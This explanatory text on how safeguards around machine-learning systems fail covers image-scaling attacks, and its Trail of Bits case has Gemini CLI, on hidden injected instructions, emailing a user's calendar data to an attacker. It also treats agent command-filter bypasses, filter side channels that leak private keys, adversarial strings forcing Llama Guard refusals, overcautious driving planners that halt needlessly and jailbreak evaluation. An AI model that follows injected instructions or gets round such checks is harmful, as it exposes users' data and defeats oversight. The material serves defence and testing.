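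According to BlackBerry's *Bypass remediation independently validated* (2019), the testing company SE Labs then altered malware using the same method and others, and the new version blocked every variation. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its announcement doesn't give the number of files. On 7 September, seven weeks after the fix, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Skylight had not been able to verify the fix in the business edition.

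Skylight was confident that a similar process would defeat other products that relied only on machine learning, but TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* called this unclear. Skylight and CERT recommended keeping older methods, such as fixed patterns and rules, alongside the model.

An exemption can also be much narrower than one based on resemblance. Antivirus software could exempt one exact file by its hash, but every update to the game would then need a new entry. It could instead exempt anything with the maker's digital signature, which covers updates but fails if somebody steals the signing key. Neither would help if engineers also retrained the model to classify the exempt program as safe, so they should test for that separately by adding pieces of the program to known malware.

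### Pictures that change when they shrink

The photo service shrinks every upload to 224 by 224 pixels for the model, while members see the original. Suppose that part of a gun advertisement is a dark patch of four by four pixels, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and that the seller has brightened four of them:

```
220   30  220   30
 30   30   30   30
220   30  220   30
 30   30   30   30
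```

The simplest way to halve the patch's width and height, called nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block of four and ignores the rest. If the software copies the top-left pixel of each block, the model receives this:

```
220  220
220  220
```

Members see a dark pistol with pale specks, and the model receives a pale patch. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid of this size to explain the attack. It also presents a picture of sheep that a demonstration program for Caffe, a machine-learning toolkit, shrank into a picture of a wolf and labelled "white wolf". *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes a 2019 follow-up, *Seeing is Not Believing*, which attacked several common scaling methods.

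In general, the attacker has a source picture *S*, such as the gun advertisement, and a target *T*, such as a lawn. The attacker looks for the smallest change *d* for which

every pixel of shrink(*S* + *d*) is within *e* of the same pixel of *T*

where *e* is a small tolerance. The model plays no part in this calculation, so the attack works even on a model that resists adversarial examples. The attacker needs only the scaling method and the size of the shrunken picture. There are few common choices, and a handful of test uploads can reveal which one the service uses, so a query limit would hardly matter.

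Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why so many scaling methods have this weakness. To compute each pixel of the small picture, the software combines the pixels inside a window on the large one, then moves the window along. If a square picture shrinks by a factor *b* in each direction and the window is *w* pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

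*w*²/*b*²

A phone photo cropped to 2,240 by 2,240 pixels shrinks by a factor of 10 on each side. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each output pixel from a single original pixel, so only 1 percent of the original pixels affect the result. Bilinear scaling, a common default, uses a weighted average of two pixels in each direction, which raises the share to 4 percent. The attacker needs to change only those pixels.

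Quiring and colleagues examined three widely used image libraries: OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and the one in TensorFlow 1.14. For most scaling methods, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window the same size however much the picture shrank. Pillow widened it in proportion, except for nearest-neighbour scaling. When they attacked all three libraries (using TensorFlow 1.13), the model recognised the attacker's target in the shrunken pictures almost every time. They also showed the full-size pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most missed the hidden picture once the original was more than five times larger than the shrunken copy. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, people always spotted it.

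The team recommends area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block. In the patch above, each block would average (220 + 3 × 30)/4 = 77.5, so the pistol would stay fairly dark. To raise the average to 220, the seller would have to brighten every pixel to at least 115, and a pixel could be that dark only if the other three were at 255, so the pistol would disappear for members too.

Averaging takes longer and can blur details. Traces of the attack also sometimes made the model give a wrong answer, though not the one the attacker wanted. Quiring and colleagues therefore also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaling method will use with the median of its neighbours. Attackers who knew about the filter couldn't control the result without leaving obvious marks. The team could analyse the problem this completely because scaling is simple arithmetic, unlike the workings of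 a trained model.

Services can also try to detect image-scaling attacks. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports that software can reliably recognise attacks that replace the whole shrunken picture, even if the attacker knows about the detector. According to Quiring's earlier study, a service that relies on detection alone must still decide what to do with the pictures it rejects.

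In 2020 the problem looked nearly solved. Konrad Rieck, who worked on both studies, told TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had reported a real attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concluded that these attacks were easy to detect and defeat, and that only some popular tools were vulnerable by default.

### Instructions hidden by scaling

Five years later, the security company Trail of Bits used the same weakness against language models. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk. The pictures worked as prompt injections on Google's Gemini website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits worked out each system's scaling method by sending it test pictures such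 as chequerboards.

The company's most serious example used Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a text window. The researchers connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps, and kept the default configuration, which approved every tool call without asking the user. When the user uploaded the picture, the agent sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the picture, while Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size version, which would have falsely reassured a careful user.

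Trail of Bits demonstrated these attacks itself and reported none by anyone else. It gave no version numbers and described no fix by the suppliers. It recommended limiting the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users exactly what the model receives. It also said that text in an image should never start a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

Trail of Bits advised against just looking for the least vulnerable scaling method. This seems to conflict with the case for area scaling, but the two teams had different targets. Quiring and colleagues tested whether a classifier would mistake one object for another, while a language model might still read a few faint words that survive averaging. Averaging is probably a good repair for the photo service, but it would be unwise to rely on it for an agent that can send email unless the agent's actions are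 also checked.

Reviewers at the photo service should see the original image and the shrunken copy side by side. Without the original, they may see only a lawn and approve the image. They may also need the shrunken copy to understand why the model missed a pistol.

### Attempts that a phone did not count

An attacker is unlikely to fool a phone's fingerprint reader within five attempts if the phone counts every attempt. *BrutePrint* (Chen and He, 2023) reports two flaws in how phones count failed attempts.

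One flaw came from features meant to help the fingerprint reader tolerate imperfect scans. A phone takes several images during one press and accepts the press if any of them matches. If the sensor reports an error, such as garbled data, the phone cancels the attempt and doesn't count it. On the affected phones, the software could compare the earlier images with the owner's fingerprint and then cancel the attempt because the last image had an error. An attacker who caused such an error each time could make guesses that weren't counted.

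The other flaw affected phones that kept comparing fingerprints during a lockout. They didn't unlock, but their behaviour revealed whether a print had matched, so the attacker could use a matching print once the lockout ended.

| Phone | Operating system | Intended attempts at the lock screen | Flaw | Attempts achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi Mi 11 Ultra | Android 11 | 20 | Both | Unlimited |
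| Vivo X60 Pro | Android 11 | 5 | Both | Unlimited |
| OnePlus 7 Pro | Android 11 | 5 | Cancelled attempts | Unlimited |
| OPPO Reno Ace | Android 10 | 20 | Cancelled attempts | Unlimited |
| Samsung Galaxy S10+ | Android 9 | 50 | Cancelled attempts | Unlimited |
| OnePlus 5T | Android 8 | 20 | Cancelled attempts | Unlimited |
| Huawei Mate 30 Pro 5G | HarmonyOS 2 | 20 | Matching during lockout | Unlimited |
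| Huawei P40 | HarmonyOS 2 | 20 | Matching during lockout | Unlimited |
| Apple iPhone SE | iOS 14.5.1 | 5 | Cancelled attempts | 15 |
| Apple iPhone 7 | iOS 14.4.1 | 5 | Cancelled attempts | 15 |

With a 1 in 50,000 chance per attempt, 15 attempts give a stranger about a 3 in 10,000 chance of unlocking an iPhone, instead of 1 in 10,000. Unlimited attempts make success almost certain. At one attempt per second, the average wait is 50,000 seconds, or 13.9 hours, and 36 hours of trying succeed with probability

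1 − (49,999/50,000)^129,600 = 92.5 percent.

These figures match Chen and He's estimates for the slowest of six phones. The fastest would take about 2.9 hours on average with one enrolled finger, or 40 minutes with the maximum number enrolled.

The attacker would need to keep the phone for that long, open its back, insert about $15 worth of electronics and have a large collection of fingerprint images. The iPhones resisted this part of the attack because they encrypt the data passing from the sensor to the processor. The estimates may also be somewhat optimistic. In a test on the OnePlus 7 Pro, images of the enrolled finger adapted from another sensor unlocked the phone only 71 percent of the time. But *InfinityGauntlet* (Chen, Yu and Zhai, 2023), a peer-reviewed study involving one of the same researchers, reports succeeding on that model in less than an hour with artificial fingerprints.

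Chen and He tested their own phones and reported no thefts. They proposed their own fix and did not announce one from a manufacturer. The phone would count cancelled attempts separately and, after too many, refuse to unlock on any attempt that contained an error, even if one of the images matched. They also recommended encrypting the sensor's data and making the phone behave the same way whether or not a print matches.

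The researchers also found that all the apps on a phone shared one count of failed fingerprint attempts, and that unlocking the screen reset it. Someone who already knew the passcode could therefore guess fingerprints in a payment app, unlock the screen before reaching the limit and start again. On nine of the ten phones, this defeated the limit in the phone's own payment app, its own privacy app or both.

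The photo service's token bucket could have similar bugs. It deducts tokens after the model has answered, so an upload that ends in a network error might use no tokens even if the picture appears on the site. The software could instead take ten tokens before running the model and return nine if the answer is "allowed". It also has to check and reduce the balance in a single step. Otherwise, if 50 uploads arrive together and the server reads the balance for all of them before reducing it, all 50 could go through on one remaining token. The code that restores tokens needs checking too. If a successful appeal wiped out all of a member's earlier penalties, the gun seller could upload a picture of a toy rifle, appeal when it is blocked, and continue the search.

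### Gateways, model servers and command filters

Some safeguards need broad access to work. A model gateway, for example, is a program that connects all of a company's applications to outside models. It can enforce spending limits and remove private data, but it usually stores the company's access keys and receives every prompt. An attacker who breaks into the gateway can read those prompts and use the keys to send queries at the company's expense, bypassing the spending limits.

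A model server loads models into memory and runs them on request, so it handles data from untrusted users. In 2025 Trail of Bits disclosed memory corruption in one such program, NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. Memory corruption, in which a program writes data where it shouldn't, can crash the program and sometimes lets an attacker run code. An attacker who can run code on the server could alter the model's answers directly.

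Programming agents often have a command filter, which runs harmless commands and asks the user to approve others. Trail of Bits bypassed the approval step in three agent platforms and ran code of its choice. Its image-scaling report summarises earlier attacks on programming agents. Some used unsafe actions that an isolated environment still allowed, some exploited overly broad lists of permitted websites, and others changed the configuration to switch off user confirmation.

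Each of these methods suggests a question for the inventory. Could an attacker receive stolen data through a permitted website, for example by opening an account there? Can the agent edit the file that says when it needs permission? If it can, an injected instruction can make it change the file first. Like Maya's list of payees, those settings should be kept where the agent can't change them.

Command filters also have to interpret commands exactly as the operating system will. Many ordinary tools, including some for searching files, have options that start another program. A filter that checks only the tool's name would approve the search and everything the option starts. Quotation marks and special characters can cause a similar mismatch if the filter divides the text differently from the shell. A safer design avoids the shell, has the agent supply the tool and each option as separate values,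 and allows only listed options. Like any allowlist, this will block some useful work.

### Smaller safeguards with fewer powers

An operator can avoid some of these flaws by removing code. If museums post only a few photos of antique pistols a week, staff can approve them by hand and delete the exemption list. The operator could also delete the shrinking code by requiring every upload to be 224 by 224 pixels, although no photo-sharing site would limit users to such small pictures.

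Code that has to stay should get only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege. The photo service could run its decoder as a separate process that receives one file and returns pixels, with no access to the network, the accounts or the thresholds. An attacker who took over the decoder could then choose the pixels for their own picture, which they could do anyway by uploading a different one. The operator must start a fresh process for each file, because otherwise the attacker could also alter the next member's picture.

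Components that read the same file should all use the results of one decoder. Suppose the model's decoder takes only the first frame of an animation, while members' browsers play every frame. The gun seller could put a lawn in the first frame and a pistol in the second. The service can prevent this by decoding each upload once, saving the pixels as a new, plain file and discarding the original. The model, the fingerprint store and the members then receive pictures made from the same pixels. Members lose their animations unless the service checks every frame.

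The same idea applies to Cylance, whose software scored text at the end of a file even though that text had no effect on what the malware did. A detector could ignore such additions, but some legitimate installers store their contents there, and malware might then hide in the part the detector ignores.

The libraries a service uses can also change over time. An engineer who replaces Pillow with OpenCV to make the photo service faster may keep the setting "bilinear" and assume that nothing else has changed. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, this replacement would cut the window from 20 pixels to 2 when a picture is shrunk by a factor of 10, making scaling attacks much harder for people to notice. The operator can pin its dependencies by recording the exact version and hash of every library and refusing to install anything else. Pinning also prevents a tampered new release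 from being installed automatically.

However, a pinned library keeps its old bugs. Someone has to read the security warnings for each pinned library and install fixes promptly. They can test every update with a few images that are known to look different when shrunk.

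## Preventing safeguards from leaking information or blocking legitimate use

A safeguard can help an attacker even when its code has no bugs. Each time the photo service blocks a picture, the member learns something about the checks, and sometimes about other members. Anyone who can trigger a check on purpose may also be able to use it to block an honest user.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the caption search takes 20 milliseconds and the image model takes 300, and the service stops at the first check that fails. Even if every blocked upload gets the same "Upload refused" message, the gun seller can tell from the delay which check failed.

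If the service reveals which check failed, the seller can work on one check at a time. Suppose the seller has ten captions, ten croppings and ten network addresses to choose from, and only one of each gets through. Finding the right combination then takes at most 30 uploads, compared with up to 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10) if the service hides which check failed. To hide this, the service has to run every check before answering and send all refusals after the same delay, so it uses computing time on pictures it has already decided to block.

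A refusal can also reveal what other people have sent. Security researchers call this a side channel, because the system's behavior gives an attacker information that nobody meant to disclose. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested Blacklight, the detector that compares each upload with everyone's earlier ones. They sent it 1,000 small pictures, as if from ordinary users, then sent the same 1,000 again with 1,000 new ones. Blacklight rejected every repeated picture and none of the new ones.

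An employer with a leaked photograph of its factory could use such a detector to find out whether an employee had tried to post it that day, even if the service never published it. The employer must already have the picture or a near-copy, so this attack can't reveal unknown pictures.

### Filters that confirm a guess

GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching its training data, to avoid copying other people's code. If Copilot writes a passage while the filter is on, the passage was probably not in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues tested this with randomly chosen changes to tqdm, a popular programming library. Copilot could reproduce the code from every change made after October 2021, but not from many of the earlier ones, so GitHub probably stopped collecting training data that month.

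The code was public, so the date was hardly a sensitive secret. The team simulated a more serious leak with GPT-Neo, a public language model. They added 1,000 private keys, which are secret strings used to log in to servers, to the list of texts that the output filter blocks. The model itself had never seen these keys. The attack recovered them piece by piece:

1. Start with the standard line that opens every such key.
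2. Guess the next token, and write the line and the guess over and over, so that the model is almost certain to repeat them.
3. If the model repeats the guess, the guess is wrong. If it writes something else, the filter has probably blocked a match, so the guess is right.
4. Add the correct token and guess the next one.

This recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries depending on model size. At 100 queries a day, one account would need more than nine years to make that many queries, so a query limit would help. A better defence would be to keep the keys off the list and block anything formatted as a private key. A refusal would then reveal only that the attacker's guess looked like a key.

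Even cutting long inputs short can leak information. A language model can read only a fixed number of tokens, and software commonly drops the earliest text when a prompt is too long. The researchers gave GPT-2, an older model, a prompt that said their favourite colour was red, followed by filler and a question asking for the colour. If GPT-2 could no longer name it, the filler had pushed the first sentence out. By using a repeated pair of characters as filler, they could tell whether GPT-2 treated the pair as one token or two. They then tested longer strings until they had recovered its whole vocabulary of tokens. That took 820 million queries, but checking how a particular text divides into tokens took only about 30,000 queries per megabyte of text. GPT-2's vocabulary is public and includes the names of Reddit users. A vocabulary built from medical records might contain names that nobody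 intended to publish.

### Shared prompt caches

A prompt cache stores the work a language model has done on the beginning of a prompt, so that later prompts with the same beginning cost less and get faster answers. A cache shared by all users can reveal what one of them sent, so its operator faces the same choice as Blacklight's operator, even though the cache isn't a safeguard. Switching the cache off would be expensive. The Claude Code team, quoted in Willison (2026), credits caching with making long-running agents feasible and subscription limits more generous.

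*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that differences in response time could expose other users' prompts. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in late 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of those eight, including OpenAI, shared the cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

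Separating accounts at the provider doesn't help customers who share an account. The relay company OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests to many providers, usually under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, using 250 pairs of requests for each arrangement. The table shows whether one user's prompt affected the response to another's.

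| Provider | Separate accounts, used directly | Separate OpenRouter accounts | OpenRouter with each user's own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached text reported in 100 percent of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in response times | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached text reported in 4.8 percent of tests | No sharing found |

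OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply further, and Fahey reports no fix.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. Its test doesn't depend on timing, because providers report in each response how many tokens came from the cache. The researchers controlled both relay accounts used in the test, here called Alice's and Bob's.

1. Alice sends a long random text.
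2. Bob sends the same text.
3. Alice sends it again.
4. Bob sends a different random text.

If the provider reports cached tokens at steps 2 and 3 only, Bob's request has used a cache entry created by Alice's. If it reports them at step 3 only, the cache works and keeps Alice's and Bob's entries separate. Without Alice's second request, the test couldn't distinguish a secure cache from one that wasn't working.

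All five open-source relay programs that the team tested leaked information between customers who shared a provider account, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 models tested leaked, and these carried about a third of the sampled traffic. A relay can't always solve this by giving each customer a separate space at the provider. Anthropic separates caches by workspace when customers use it directly, but it allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

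The tests so far show that a customer can confirm that somebody sent a particular long text, such as a competitor's secret instructions, but cannot identify the sender. Recovering unknown text is much harder. On one OpenRouter route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text, carrying 16 bits in total, equivalent to guessing correctly among four options eight times in a row.

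A relay can add a secret marker to each customer's prompts so that one customer's text never matches another's in the cache. If the marker comes after the public part, such as the tool descriptions that every user of a programming agent sends, customers can still share the cached work for that part. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by only 1.7 to 2.5 percent. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes a similar method in which providers tie cache entries to the logged-in user.

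*Mirage* (2026) instead keeps the cache shared and blurs response times once it detects signs of probing. This preserves more sharing, but the operator has to recognise the attack first. Blurring response times also wouldn't conceal the cached-token counts that Sun and colleagues used, so the provider would have to hide those too, although customers may want them to check their bills.

Encryption can also leak information. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review, describes research on chat services that sent each token in its own encrypted packet, so the packet sizes revealed the token lengths. From these lengths alone, a model reconstructed 29 percent of the assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 55 percent. Services could hide the lengths by sending several tokens together, which delays the text, or by padding every packet to the same size, which uses more data.

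### Refusals provoked on purpose

An attacker may trigger a safeguard deliberately to block legitimate requests. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) added short strings to harmless requests to make safeguards refuse them. Their main target, Llama Guard 3, is a language model that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and ordinary software then blocks the unsafe ones. To make the strings, they started from an openly dangerous request and repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it, keeping versions that were shorter and less obviously harmful but still triggered the safeguard. The resulting strings were mostly nonsense, about 30 characters long, and placing them at the end of harmless requests caused more than 97 percent of those requests to be blocked.

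The attacks worked less well on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused at most 16 percent of requests. The researchers could only query GPT-4o, while they had access to Llama Guard's internals. But even when they attacked Llama Guard 3 through queries alone, it blocked 51 to 87 percent of requests. Existing defences against harmful prompts reduced the stronger attack's success rate to about 40 percent at best. Some of them also made the safeguard less accurate, so that it caught fewer than 30 percent of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10 percent of safe ones.

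The attacker has to get the string into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a template that the victim's software adds to every prompt. Somebody with that much access could often do more damage in other ways, although a series of odd refusals might attract less attention than a deleted file. Maya's assistant could be easier to attack by email, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. If its software screens her request together with her whole inbox, one email containing such a string could block every task. The software should therefore screen each email separately and set aside only the one it flags.

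### Boxes beside the road

Driving software usually plans cautiously, and in *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) found ways to exploit this without touching the car. Their program placed harmless objects around simulated cars and searched for arrangements that made the cars stop unnecessarily. It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. One was probably a programming mistake, and the other eight came from overly cautious settings or rules.

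One of Apollo's rules checks whether a lane is wide enough for the car. It uses a car width of 2.11 metres and requires 0.4 metres of clearance from any stationary object. Suppose two cardboard boxes stand 2.7 metres apart, just outside the lines of a narrow lane. The rule leaves 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres, which is less than the car's width, so Apollo classifies the lane as blocked, although the car would fit with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side.

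Autoware leaves even more room. In simulation, an Autoware car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes that were well off the road, and it was still stopped half an hour later. Code inspection confirmed that it would never move. The team also had a person drive a real car past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park, then fed the lidar data to Autoware's planner, which returned a decision to stop in every frame.

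At a junction with four stop signs, Apollo waits for vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it. It counted even parked bicycles if they were within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, so two bicycles parked beside the road kept the simulated car waiting forever.

These results don't show that commercial cars have the same flaws. Wan and colleagues mention a Waymo car that traffic cones held up for more than ten minutes, but nobody outside the company knew the cause. They also warn that smaller safety margins could cause collisions, and suggest the margin could vary with speed. If Apollo reduced its margin from 0.4 to 0.2 metres at walking pace, the boxes would leave 2.3 metres and the car could creep past, so an attacker could still slow the car down but not keep it stopped.

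### Lockouts and shared quotas

A lockout blocks an account after too many failed logins, no matter who made them. Suppose the photo service locks an account for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords. Anyone who knows a member's user name can then keep that member out all day by entering five wrong passwords every 15 minutes, or 480 a day. Doing this to 1,000 members takes fewer than six requests a second, which a home computer can send.

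The service can reduce this problem by counting failures separately for each combination of account and device. A stranger's wrong passwords then don't block the member from logging in on the phone they used yesterday. The stranger can spread guesses over many devices, so the service still needs an overall limit for each account. When that limit is reached, the service could ask for a second proof of identity on new devices instead of locking the account.

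Attackers can also use the other limits to block legitimate users. If the photo service suspends accounts after ten blocked uploads, someone who steals a rival shop's password can get the shop suspended in a minute. If users share a fingerprint store, an attacker can upload a campaign group's poster before the group does, so that the software rejects the original as a near-copy.

An attacker can use up a shared quota without access to the victim's account. Suppose the bakery and nine other shops use one supplier account that allows 10,000 model calls a day. Anyone who floods one shop's assistant with emails can use up the allowance for all ten. The operator could reserve 500 calls for each shop and share only the other 5,000, though some reserved calls might go unused on quiet days. Limits per network address create a similar problem in universities and offices, where thousands of people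 may share one address.

### What to tell people, and when to ban them

There is a strong case for informative error messages. Far more honest people than attackers may see them, and an honest person who doesn't know what went wrong will usually try again, which can trigger other safeguards. Suppose a father uploads a photo of a toy rifle and sees only "Upload refused". He may think his connection failed and try three more times. If each blocked upload uses ten tokens, those three tries would empty a full bucket of 30, and a detector might also flag the near-copies as an attack.

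The photo service can give the exact reason for a refusal when that reveals nothing useful, as with an oversized file. For other refusals, it can name the rule ("This picture appears to advertise a weapon") without revealing which check fired or the score. The father then knows to appeal rather than retry, and a gun seller learns little that wasn't already obvious. Staff who handle the appeal can see the details.

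Maya owns the money, so her screen should show that the assistant requested £950 and that her limit is £500. The assistant shouldn't receive this explanation, because an attacker's email could contain instructions to retry within whatever limit the error message reveals. The system can still tell the assistant about harmless mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format, which it has to correct to finish the task.

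The service can block a picture at once but close the account later, as Steven Chen and colleagues suggested, to hide which upload led to the closure. In the earlier token-bucket example, each day of delay gives the attacker up to 96 extra queries. The delay also hides the reason from innocent members, so the closure notice should explain how to appeal. Once staff have ruled out an attack, they should tell the member which pictures were involved.

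### Whose records to compare

Separate stores for each account protect members' privacy but let attackers start over with each new account. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a shared detector that rejects a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones. A single rejection would then be weaker evidence that someone else had sent the picture, though an attacker would get a few more queries through.

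The service could also share records only among new accounts, since people who open accounts in bulk mostly have new ones. Each established member would have a separate store, which would protect their privacy and prevent strangers from causing their pictures to be rejected. An attacker could get around this by buying old accounts, but these should cost more than new ones.

### When a check fails or cannot run

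A fail-closed system blocks an action when a check fails or cannot run, and a fail-open system allows it. An attacker who can crash the check can bypass it in a fail-open system, or stop the service for everyone in a fail-closed one.

Each fail-closed check also makes accidental outages more likely. If five checks each work 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, all five work at the same time about 99.5 percent of the time (0.999⁵). The service would be down for about 44 hours a year, compared with 9 hours for one check.

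The right choice depends on what happens while the system waits. The table gives a reasonable starting point for three systems.

| Situation | Payment agent | Photo filter | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check cannot run | Hold the payment | Hold pictures from new accounts; publish those from established members and check them later | Slow down, use the remaining sensors and head for a safe place to stop |
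| A check raises an alarm | Hold the payment and show Maya the details | Hold the picture and offer an appeal | Brake for an object in the car's path; slow down for one beside it |
| Alarms keep recurring | Set aside the emails that cause them, and leave Maya's account open | Limit the account's blocked uploads, and close it later if staff confirm an attack | Ask a remote operator for help, and warn other cars about the spot |
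| Who gets the details | Maya, but not the model or the email's sender | Staff handling the appeal | The remote operator and the engineers |

Waiting usually costs Maya little. Suppose a late payment costs her £2 in fees and goodwill, and a fraudulent one costs £500. Paying without the check would be worthwhile only if fewer than one in 250 payments were fraudulent. Her ordinary fraud rate may well be lower, but it's a poor guide if attackers can cause the outage and send fake invoices during it. She still needs a way to pay urgent bills herself, such as her bank's own app, or an attacker could stop her flour deliveries by keeping the check offline.

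The photo filter can treat members differently because most mistakes are reversible. Staff can take down a gun advertisement an hour later, although some buyers will have seen it. A service that screens for images of child abuse should hold every member's uploads, since publishing such an image even briefly does serious harm.

When a safety check stops working in a moving vehicle, stopping (failing closed) and driving on without the check (failing open) can both be dangerous. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 45 + 75 = 120 metres to stop. If a car halts on a motorway, anyone following more closely than that may hit it unless they can swerve. Wan and colleagues also point to exit ramps and the road outside a fire station as places where a needless stop could be especially harmful. But a car that drives on without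 the check may hit a pedestrian.

The car therefore needs a planned response for each fault, which a backup controller can carry out. If the camera fails on a motorway but the radar still works, the car might slow gradually with its hazard lights on and pull onto the hard shoulder. If both fail, it may have to brake in its lane despite the traffic behind. A remote operator can sometimes help once the car has stopped. In the Waymo case, however, the car requested remote help twice, which made the situation worse, and a roadside team had to come out.

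## Testing the whole system and judging whether its safeguards suffice

Anyone who uploads a gun advertisement to the photo service has to get past the model, the checks and the limits, so the operator should test all three together, in five steps.

1. Define the harmful outcome. For the photo service, this could be "a picture that buyers would recognise as a gun advertisement stays public for an hour". A wrong label from the model doesn't count if a reviewer removes the picture in time, just as a missed stop sign mattered in the simulated car only if the car failed to stop.
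2. Tell the testers how the safeguards work. They should have the code, the thresholds and the rules, but not passwords or secret keys, which the operator can change if they leak.
3. Attack the assembled system through every route in the component inventory, with a fixed budget of uploads and accounts.
4. Switch off one safeguard and attack again, then do the same for each of the others. The testers should redesign the attack every time, since an attacker would also take advantage of the gap.
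5. Run honest uploads through each version of the system and count how many it stops.

### Testers who know too little

Step 2 matters even for software that nobody installed as a safeguard. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) ran label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier with ordinary image preparation in front of it. They measured the total change to each picture, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. The table shows their results for the untargeted HopSkipJump attack.

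| Preparation | Attack that ignores it | Attack designed around it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The uninformed attack wastes queries on changes that the preparation discards. An informed attacker shrinks the picture first, runs the search at 224 by 224 pixels, and then calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that will produce the altered small picture after shrinking. This method doesn't work when the preparation involves rounding or JPEG compression, so the attacker instead favours changes that survive those steps.

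Running the uninformed attack for longer didn't make it as effective as the informed one. In tests of a different attack, with shrinking and with JPEG compression, the uninformed version's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, well short of the informed version's results. A tester who only increased the query budget would still overestimate the service's security.

Sitawarin and colleagues describe existing attacks as up to seven times less effective against a system that prepares its input, meaning that the attacks need a change up to seven times as large, not seven times as many queries. Part of that increase comes from how they measure the change. A picture 1,024 pixels wide has 21 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide. Spread over all of them, a total change of 16.5 in the larger picture is about as faint as a change of 3.6 in the smaller one, so a person might not notice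 any difference.

An attacker can find out how a service prepares pictures for its model. About 40 queries are enough to find two pictures that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels. Both pictures are so close to the model's boundary between those labels that almost any further change that reaches the model will alter at least one label. The attacker then guesses a preparation step, such as bilinear shrinking to 224 pixels, and changes both pictures in ways that this step would discard. If both labels stay the same over repeated trials, the guess is probably right.

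On models that developers had published on Hugging Face, this took an average of 49 queries when the attacker considered only common ways of resizing, and 632 when any size from 200 to 800 pixels was possible. The attacker needs to do this only once and can use the result for every later picture.

Real services often combine several steps to prepare an image, and knowing the steps then helps an attacker less. With shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression combined, this knowledge reduced the size of the change to the image in a targeted attack from 283 to 154, compared with 19 for a model without any preparation.

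Two studies show that how effective a safeguard appears depends on the attack used to test it. *MissClick* (2026) tests models that decide where to click on a computer screen. JPEG compression at quality 75 cut an attack's success rate on one model from 75 percent to below 21 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary screens from 84 to 79 percent. According to the paper, the attack had not taken compression into account. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tests detectors of AI-generated pictures. One attack still worked after the same level of compression, and the detectors recognised only 0.46 percent of the fake pictures. The study also tested compression without an attack, so that readers could separate the two effects.

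A defence can also work when tested alone but fail when used with a model. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes an attack that jointly exploits weaknesses in the shrinking code, its defences and the classifier. Most existing defences against image-scaling attacks were ineffective against it. The operator of the photo service should therefore repeat the attack on the whole service after switching to area scaling, not just check that hidden pictures no longer appear.

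### Success at equal budgets

Testers also have to decide how many attempts to make. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue that comparisons between attacks are misleading unless each gets the same number of calls to the target. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to provide harmful answers it would normally refuse. For a budget of *B* calls, they calculate

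success rate at *B* = requests that succeed within *B* calls / all requests.

Every answer the target generates counts as a call, including refusals and blocked answers. He and colleagues chose calls as the unit because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can't measure how much computation a commercial model uses.

They re-tested 11 attacks. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, of four of them across five target models. BoN sends randomly altered copies of a request, while the other three use a second language model to write the prompts.

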